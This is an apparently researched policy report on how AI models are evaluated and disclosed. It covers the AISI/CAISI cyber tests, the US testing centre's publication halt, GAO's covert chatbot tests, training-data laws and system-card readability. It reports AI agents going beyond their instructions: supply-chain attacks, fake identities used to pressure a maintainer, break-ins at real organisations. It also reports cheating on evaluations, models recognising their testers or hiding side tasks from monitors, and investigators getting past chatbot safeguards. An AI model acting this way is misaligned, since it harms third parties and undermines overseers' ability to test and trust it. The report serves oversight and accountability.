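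Kimi K3 is a different case because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint results on 23 July, early enough for defenders to read them before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not describe any agreement with Moonshot. How Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two bodies could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 software flaws.

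On that benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

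Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. It shows that Kimi K3 can succeed, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.5, which succeeded twice, is better.

The written findings refer to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison is a fair measure of skill, but criminals would get the American models with safeguards on, so they might find Kimi K3 more useful than its scores suggest.

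In its September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used simulations to test whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that the real target depends on) that was outside its instructions. According to The Next Web, a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI published this on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI's system card had already reported similar results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the card described independent tests in which Astra attempted such attacks and created fake identities, but that the launch announcement left them out. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in the subject. The announcement said that Sol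 went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because they come from different tests. But someone who read only the announcement would have thought Astra was much better behaved than Sol, whereas AISI found the opposite in its simulations. Neither test shows how often the public version, with its filters on, would do this in ordinary use.

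### AISI's own incident

AISI has also disclosed an incident in its own testing. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents in a routine test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI described the actions as directed at real people and organisations. It made them public by 6 August, about a week after the test.

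OpenAI published its own account, explaining that AISI had given the agents live internet access to make conditions closer to a human attacker's, and had disabled the cyber filters on OpenAI's model. The instructions listed the simulated networks to attack and some systems that were off limits. Of 19 events, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributed the others to another company's models. AISI then published two posts, one on 1 October about its security changes and remaining work, and one on 23 October about why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

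The public heard about this incident much sooner than about Google's or Anthropic's earliest ones. AISI was still investigating its own test, as the companies had investigated theirs. Readers can compare AISI's account with OpenAI's, but OpenAI had an interest in pointing out how few of the events involved its model.

### The American testing centre

The US government's main body for testing models is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in President Trump's second term, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

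CAISI used to publish a good deal. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, gave scores for seven models on tests of hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and measured how far models' answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the centre tested DeepSeek's newest model in April 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, also listed its agreements with other bodies, including one on evaluating models that federal agencies buy. The Chinese models were open to anyone, so the centre could test them without their developers' permission. It had worked more closely with American developers, as in the evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that it conducted jointly with AISI and that were published in late 2024.

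In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. It cites unnamed people as saying that the halt was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order, and that testing continued internally. White House officials also had the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

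The joint Kimi K3 evaluation came out during the halt, and the centre updated it in August. Officials may have been willing to allow it because it found American models ahead of a Chinese one. They may also have had little choice, because AISI could publish it anyway.

The executive order, signed on 2 June, set up a separate, more secret process. It asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the government will classify the benchmark for deciding which models the process covers, and that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision on each model. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out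 which attacks the government can detect. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker reason to hide how many models the government has reviewed.

The White House finished the framework for these tests by early August and has kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted Astra because Sam Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive". On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on restricting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In the autumn, the administration also refused to hand over key framework documents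 after a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

### The report that CAISSI staff answer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. On 8 November, AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

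Critics told AP they feared the executive branch would politicise the centre's decisions, or alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI, and did not confirm or deny the new arrangement. It said in a statement that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

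The evidence that staff have been asked to report this way is therefore fairly thin, though the October report also suggests it. The centre's dependence on the White House is easier to establish. In April the administration forced out a new director within days of his appointment. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. For the public, the order to stop publishing in June probably mattered more than the reporting line, because readers can't notice a softened finding if the centre publishes no findings.

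### Regulators that publish little about companies

The EU's AI Office has published general guidance such as the Code of Practice, but it does not seem to have published a finding about a named model. Before fining a provider, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, so the developer would see the case against it before the public did.

California's Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first yearly summary of incidents until 2027. The summary will leave out names, so readers won't be able to reliably match incidents with companies. It may also omit the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody and may not have met the state's definition of a reportable incident. A low count would therefore be weak evidence that few incidents occurred in 2026.

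The Federal Trade Commission normally keeps an investigation private until it sues or settles, and then publishes a complaint. It takes public comments on most settlements before making them final. It can also order companies to provide information for a study of their industry. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about their AI partnerships and investments, and its staff published a report a year later. That is slow when a developer may replace a model within months, but the commission can demand documents that AISI has to request.

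### Oversight bodies inside companies

OpenAI published its Safety and Security Committee's general recommendations in September 2024, after a review of the company's safety practices. The company doesn't usually disclose what the committee advised about a particular model. Senator Blumenthal has asked about rejected recommendations, and an answer would show whether the committee can change a decision.

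Outsiders hear about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly when the company announces an appointment. Neither body seems to publish regular reports, minutes or dissenting views. Confidentiality probably helps members speak frankly, but the bodies could publish how many releases they reviewed and delayed each year without revealing what anyone said.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September may add another oversight body. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they are keeping to the accord. It is not yet clear whether the committee will publish its findings.

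### A test without the developers' knowledge

In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They gave two of the chatbots a scenario about a bomb and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that all four refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but that the investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours.

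GAO named the four products but didn't disclose which one gave which answers, and it withheld its prompts. Readers therefore can't use the report to choose the safest chatbot. Matching answers to products wouldn't have supported a ranking anyway, because GAO ran one test per model, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

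The companies responded in writing. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where some details in the plans had come from, and GAO answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could help an attacker. The companies had no say in when the tests happened or what they covered. The disadvantages were that GAO's staff could test only what any customer can use, and that the report came out on 18 November, about half a year after the tests.

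### Developers' leverage over evaluators

Evaluators who need more than a customer's access have to negotiate for it. Brundage and colleagues argue that this lets developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Outsiders can't tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

The paper proposes audits in which outside experts with deep access to confidential information would check a company's claims and judge its practices as a whole. It sets out four levels of assurance. At AAL-1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information and look at the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception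 by the company only at AAL-4.

One proposal for reducing developers' leverage over auditors includes standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also includes disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Under the proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors could publish a redacted report and give the full version to the board and sometimes to regulators.

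A developer could reply that it has good reasons to control access. The paper accepts that many details are legitimately confidential, and developers would show less to an evaluator that could publish anything. Negotiated access has also produced results that companies would rather not have seen, as when METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack. These reasons justify redacting trade secrets and security flaws, but they don't explain why the contract terms must also be secret, since publishing them would reveal nothing about how a model works.

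Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that already evaluate models and would probably get more work if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't affect the evidence that developers currently decide who gets access. In comments to AP, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role would be left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. Government could still run covert tests like GAO's, which a hired auditor would be unlikely to do.

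### What behavioural tests can't verify

Better contracts would not solve every problem. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests that only observe what a model does cannot verify some claims. Suppose one model conceals a goal during testing and another has no such goal. Both produce the same record, so the record can't show which model has the hidden goal. More tests of the same kind don't help if the first model keeps recognising them.

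They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the step from the test result to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also compare the access that each of 21 governance instruments seems to assume with the access that independent evaluators usually get. On their reading, better access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's AI Act, but the gap for SB 53 is too wide to close with the tools now in general use.

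Some AISI findings support their concern. In April 2026 the institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and identified one of the operators. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Seth and Sankarapu propose letting evaluators look inside the model. They cite experiments in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the experimenters had access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely get. They also knew which answers were deceptive, so the results don't show that a probe would catch a kind of deception nobody had thought to look for. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

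The best reply is that behavioural tests are good at showing that something is present. Even according to the paper, they can establish a capability and are often adequate for narrow claims about bias or robustness. AISI's finding that Astra attacked targets outside its instructions shows that this behaviour is present. A rate of zero would have been much weaker evidence that Astra would never do so.

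The claim about what laws demand is also open to dispute. SB 53, for example, requires a summary of a developer's risk assessments, not proof that a model has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding depends on judgments about what access an evaluator should have, and that a company can comply with a statute even if no one can verify the underlying claim. Their argument therefore works better as a warning to readers than as a charge that the law asks for the impossible. A developer's report that its tests found no sign of deception describes the results of those tests and does not prove that the model has no hidden goals.

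## Commercial secrecy and what it withholds

Developers limit evaluators' access partly because a model's weights, training methods and data are worth a great deal to competitors. Trade secret law protects much of this information. However, a reason that justifies withholding one fact may not justify withholding another.

### What counts as a trade secret

In California, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act uses much the same test. A company doesn't have to register a trade secret and can keep one indefinitely, but it loses protection once the information becomes public.

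Trade secret law protects against theft and broken promises, but not against competitors who work out the same thing independently. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it poached xAI's engineers and encouraged them to steal source code and other confidential information. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

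Trade secrecy doesn't give a company a general right to withhold information from the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Constitution's Takings Clause. A government that publishes one may therefore have to pay for it, but the Court limited this to data that companies had submitted under a promise of confidentiality.

### Four reasons for withholding information

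Competition is the reason for secrecy that trade-secret law recognises. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argues that a model's quality depends on data that rivals lack. For example, a developer training a model on legal material might use the courts' websites and also find less obvious collections. A rival that saw the list could obtain the same material. The argument plainly holds for methods of cleaning and mixing data, which developers find by costly experiment. It is doubtful for the rough size of a dataset, because a rounded total doesn't identify any source, though xAI says rivals could use the size to work out what they are missing.

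Security is a good reason to withhold anything an attacker could use, such as unfixed software flaws or the exact behaviour that triggers a company's monitoring. Training data is a harder case. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done it. Listing the removed papers would show an attacker what to read, but stating only that such papers were removed would help an attacker very little.

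Legal exposure is the reason for secrecy that companies are least likely to volunteer. US courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, so a developer that describes its data candidly may give plaintiffs evidence that silent rivals withhold. That risk justifies withholding lawyers' advice about a lawsuit, but it is a poor reason to hide the use of pirated books, because writers can't enforce their rights if they don't know their books were used.

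Training data can include people's names, addresses and conversations with chatbots. Publishing users' conversations would violate their privacy, so developers are right to withhold the conversations. But privacy doesn't justify refusing to say whether a dataset contains personal information, since a yes or no doesn't identify anyone.

### Training-data summaries in California and Europe

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It applies to companies of any size and covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence.

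Developers must address 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, size and purpose, and when they collected the data. They must also say whether they bought or licensed the data, how they cleaned it, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data.

Lawmakers weakened the bill after industry groups objected. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, trace how "a description" of the data became "a high-level summary" and exact sizes became ranges. They also read what the largest developers had posted by January 2026:

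- OpenAI posted a short document listing broad sources: public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.
- Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to Gemini. It acknowledged that some datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information.
- Anthropic posted the most detailed summary, which tried to cover every topic and described some of its methods for acquiring and processing data.

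xAI also names only broad groups. It put its summary in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, where someone looking for information about training data might not think to search.

The EU's summary follows a common template, which makes the companies easier to compare.

| | California's AB 2013 | EU training-content summary |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI available to Californians | General-purpose models on the EU market |
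| Format | None prescribed | The Commission's template |
| Sources | High-level summary of sources or owners | Names of the largest public datasets and most heavily scraped web domains |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the data keeps changing | Broad ranges for each kind of content |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, through another law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

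The EU summary has been due since August 2025 for new models, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Nobody seems to have systematically compared what large developers have posted in Europe. Shen and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the summaries would be informative enough to be useful.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It posted its limited summary the next day, as a precaution, and in January it asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued.

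On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because the state would not rule out taking action against it. But he found that the company had not shown it was likely to win any of its three claims.

xAI's first claim was that California was taking its trade secrets without paying for them. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had written mostly about the industry in general. It acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data, and it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of its "generalizations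 and hypotheticals". xAI could have tried to be more specific without publishing anything, because courts can receive confidential evidence under seal. Later in March, in a Supreme Court brief in a drug-industry case, xAI (2026) described its datasets as "unique".

xAI also claimed that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that a rule is closely tailored to a compelling interest. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and he applied a more lenient test. He didn't believe xAI's argument that no consumer could use such information. He did see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, partly because California had not yet shown that it needed to ask for so much.

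Finally, xAI claimed that the law is too vague because it doesn't define "dataset". Bernal noted that xAI used the word throughout its complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate (Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). However, one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

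xAI's warning that the law gives rivals a "roadmap" is hard to reconcile with the summaries that companies have posted. A competitor learns almost nothing from OpenAI's statement that it uses public data. But the list of topics in the statute is open-ended, so xAI's fear that California will later demand more isn't baseless. California told the court that the law calls only for high-level descriptions. If it wins on that argument, it may find it harder to insist on detail afterwards.

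### Why silence can cost less than disclosure

Shen and colleagues, who support transparency, call their paper's main findings "three disclosure fallacies". Two of the researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, have worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The paper calls the first fallacy the specification gap, meaning that lawmakers require information that doesn't serve their stated purpose. AB 2013's supporters wanted to protect copyright and privacy. But an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used one of her drawings needs a way to search the training data for it, and no law discussed in the paper requires developers to provide one. She may learn only that the data included copyrighted images.

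Requiring accurate disclosure doesn't ensure it. US food labels are the usual model for AI transparency, but when the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later abandoned random sampling. A summary of what went into an AI model is even harder to check, because an outsider with access only to the finished model usually can't verify it.

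The third problem, the impact gap, arises when accurate information changes nothing. Few consumers will read the summaries, and if every good model trains on copyrighted work, consumers have no alternative. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After the US required labels to list sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, since over-reporting carried little risk. Google's statement that its datasets may include copyrighted material is similarly unhelpful, because it covers everything from Search to Gemini and no one can use it to tell those products apart.

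Weak enforcement also gives developers a reason to stay silent. AB 2013 doesn't set its own penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect penalties, and they must show that the missing disclosure, not the training, cost them money. But if a developer publishes a candid summary of its training data, that summary could support a copyright or privacy claim worth far more.

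Developers could have a strong financial incentive to stay silent about their training data. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims over pirated books. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of AB 2013 is $2,500. If a court treated each day of silence as a violation, a full year would cost $912,500.

That estimate could be far too low, because a court might count violations by the number of people affected. The state's Justice Department has also requested money to monitor and enforce the law, so developers can't assume it will go unenforced. Disclosing little doesn't prevent lawsuits either. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok, alleging that they trained it on pirated books. xAI's summary would have been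 little help to them because its categories are so broad.

The largest developers have posted summaries too general to give a plaintiff much evidence, and California has not publicly challenged them.

### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the permitted grounds as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. Developers must describe the basis for a redaction where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years.

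The developer decides what to redact without sending anyone the full text for approval. The five-year rule would let an investigator compare the redacted and full versions later. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that too many redactions could undermine a disclosure. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025, before the governor's amendments, had a stronger check because officials could demand the unredacted safety protocols.

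The rule that developers must explain their redactions is most useful when a reader can see that something is missing. Because SB 53 asks for summaries of risk assessments, a developer can keep a great deal private by leaving it out of the summary, without redacting anything or explaining the omission.

### The Hugging Face reports and logs

SB 53's redaction rule did not cover the two August reports on the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI published one voluntarily and METR and Redwood wrote the other under an agreement with the company. The act therefore did not require OpenAI to justify what it removed.

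Senator Hawley objected that OpenAI had redacted important details about the internal model behind most of the attack. MeriTalk reports that he also asked why outside investigators had received limited access to some records and models. Some of the missing details could well be trade secrets, since a rival would want to know exactly how OpenAI trained a model to keep working on a task for so long. Other developers would also want that information to avoid producing the same behaviour, so the details with the most commercial value may also matter most for safety.

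OpenAI had already disclosed the model's approximate scale and some of its training aims, so it can't treat those general facts as secret. A short label on each of the other redactions, such as "training method" or "access credential", would have let readers judge whether the reason for withholding the text was plausible without revealing the content.

OpenAI withheld all the logs that House members requested. Releasing raw logs carries security risks, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold parts of them, because a competitor could train its own model on transcripts of the OpenAI model's reasoning.

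But these reasons apply less to the agents' messages to one another, which are probably less useful to a competitor than their private reasoning. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript from one of its own incidents, so it evidently thought such a record could be made safe to publish. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood access to the agents' messages, and a congressional committee could examine them on similar terms.

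### Staff agreements and whistleblowers

A company can claim a trade secret only if it tries to keep the information secret, so confidentiality agreements are partly a legal requirement. xAI makes every employee sign one. Its policy treats the whole development process as confidential, and staff can open only the datasets they need, and only for as long as a project requires.

Agreements with employees can restrict much more than the disclosure of trade secrets. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign terms under which they could lose vested equity if they criticised the company. It released former employees from those terms after the practice became public. Such terms protect a company's reputation, which trade-secret law doesn't cover.

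SB 53's whistleblower protections limit what developers can put in these contracts, because no company rule or policy can override them. Developers must tell staff about their rights, and an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it. According to ZwillGen, from 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly report that combines whistleblowers' disclosures and leaves out names.

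The act protects only staff who work on critical safety risks, so it probably doesn't cover a data engineer who knows that a model was trained on pirated books, or a contractor who helps run tests. The engineer could use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations to the government. Federal trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

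None of this protects an employee who gives a secret to a reporter. Staff therefore take a greater risk when they correct the public than when they correct officials. That difference is defensible for a weapons-related finding, but less so for a false statement in a public document, because readers remain misinformed until an official acts.

### Confidential, aggregate and delayed disclosure

Developers and governments can disclose information without making it fully public. Confidential disclosure protects trade secrets well because information shared under a duty of confidence remains secret. xAI points to orders protecting training data in copyright lawsuits, such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, as proof that courts regard the data as valuable. Under the same orders, opposing parties can inspect the data without making it public.

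When developers disclose information confidentially, the public has to trust whoever reads it. Shen and colleagues doubt that agencies have enough AI experts to check the data. Confidential disclosure therefore works better with a published conclusion. For example, an official could state that a developer's summary matched its records without revealing the records.

Aggregate figures are easier to disclose, and they protect privacy best, since a total of users or conversations identifies nobody. They also work for questions about scale, such as how many times a model exceeded its authority. They do little to help an author or illustrator find out whether a particular work is in the training data. A better compromise for them would be a tool that searches the data for that work. It would be difficult to build, partly because a near-copy or a translation might not match. A model's output doesn't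 settle the question either, because a model can reproduce a passage it never trained on. A competitor might submit millions of works to map the whole dataset, but the developer could limit the number of searches.

Delaying disclosure suits security, because a flaw becomes much less dangerous once everyone has fixed it. Delay also weakens the competition argument for secrecy, since a rival gains less today from knowing the data sources of a 2022 model. AB 2013 requires summaries even for models that developers have retired. xAI treats this as an extra burden, but secrecy matters least for those models.

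Delaying disclosure does not protect privacy, because an old conversation can embarrass someone as much as a new one. It also handles legal exposure poorly, since an author whose book a developer copied loses time waiting to find out. If a legislature allowed delays, it would need to set the publication date in advance. Otherwise a developer could keep deciding the information was still too valuable to release.

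## Technical literacy and who can use the disclosures

Even when a developer publishes a fact on time and without redactions, someone has to find it and understand it. Length is the most obvious obstacle. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment in June 2024, and its card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages in April 2026. Two months later, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached 319 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take more than ten hours. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* that he has to skip parts.

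Nobody seems to have tested how well legislators, journalists or the public understand a frontier system card. The closest evidence concerns shorter documents about simpler systems.

### Experiments with readers

For *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues recruited 235 people in the US: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public whose age, sex and race roughly matched the census. Each person read about two invented systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. They got a conventional impact assessment report for one system and a short card covering the same topics for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email arguing for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

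| Group | Email score with report | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers who had the report, so the format mattered more than the reader's job. How readers rated their own AI knowledge made no measurable difference. The public still scored lowest among readers of each document.

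The experiment probably made the card look more useful than it is. Its designers marked the emails and gave credit for mentioning risks and mitigations, which the card sets out under clear headings. A participant could score well by copying those points without understanding them. Participants also took under ten minutes on average to read the document and write their email, so even the long report must have been far shorter than a system card. Some participants thought the card left too much out.

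Bogucka and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found long model cards harder to understand than short ones. But the short cards made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy, which gives companies a small reason to prefer long ones.

All the specialists who took part in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that a non-expert analyst would understand a model card or know how to act on it. This was their opinion, not a test result, and they also complained that the standard card had so much text that they found it hard to skim themselves.

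System cards also depend on graded words such as "low" and "very low". The closest test of how people interpret such wording concerns workplace rules, not AI risk. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers read clients' AI policies, ranging from a ban to full automation. They often overestimated how much restrictive policies allowed and underestimated how much permissive ones did. Their judgments about particular uses were least accurate for policies in the middle, such as allowing AI for minor tasks. Freelancers who had seen explicit policies from other clients interpreted new ones more accurately.

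Research on disclosure laws outside AI is not encouraging either. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. They also cite a study of 18 transparency policies by Fung and colleagues, which found that such disclosures often fail.

### Reading one passage of a system card

Anthropic writes in the opening summary of its 5.1 card that, for alignment risks, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very ...". It attributes the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and refers readers to its August Risk Report.

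No one appears to have tried this passage on a sample of readers, so the middle column of the table is an informed guess.

| Words in the card | What an untrained reader might understand | What a specialist would understand |
|---|---|---|
| "alignment risks" | Something technical | Danger from the model acting against people's intentions, not from criminals using it |
| "catastrophic harm" | Any serious accident | Death or damage on a very large scale |
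| "low rather than very low" | The risk is low | The rating has got worse, and the passage gives no number for either level |
| "increased uncertainty" | The company is being modest | Anthropic has less confidence in its earlier judgment, and is not claiming that this model is more dangerous than the last |
| "recent incident disclosures" | Paperwork | AI models, including Claude, had broken into real organisations' systems |

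A specialist could also compare dates. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic staff had identified the first three break-ins by that day, though the card was probably already finished. The 5.1 card followed less than six weeks later.

Other parts of the same summary affect how far readers can rely on the rating. In Anthropic's automated audit, the new model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. The model was also unusually good at hiding side tasks, so Anthropic's statement that its monitoring found no long-term deception is weaker evidence than it looks.

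A plain summary would need to say roughly that Anthropic thinks this model is unlikely to cause a disaster by acting against people's wishes, but is less sure than it was in July. The company lost some confidence after AI models, including its own, broke into real organisations' computers during tests. The summary would also need to say that this is the company's own judgment and that it gives no figure for the risk. This is longer than the original because the original leaves out most of what a lay reader needs.

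Readability formulas would not detect this problem. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates a US school grade from the length of words and sentences:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence with the rating has 17 words and 25 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 8, suitable for a 13- or 14-year-old. The next sentence, which gives the reasons, scores about 19, well into postgraduate study. Bogucka and colleagues' card scored 11. The rating is the easiest of the three texts by this measure, but it uses "alignment" in a sense that few 14-year-olds would know. A law that set a maximum reading grade would still allow it.

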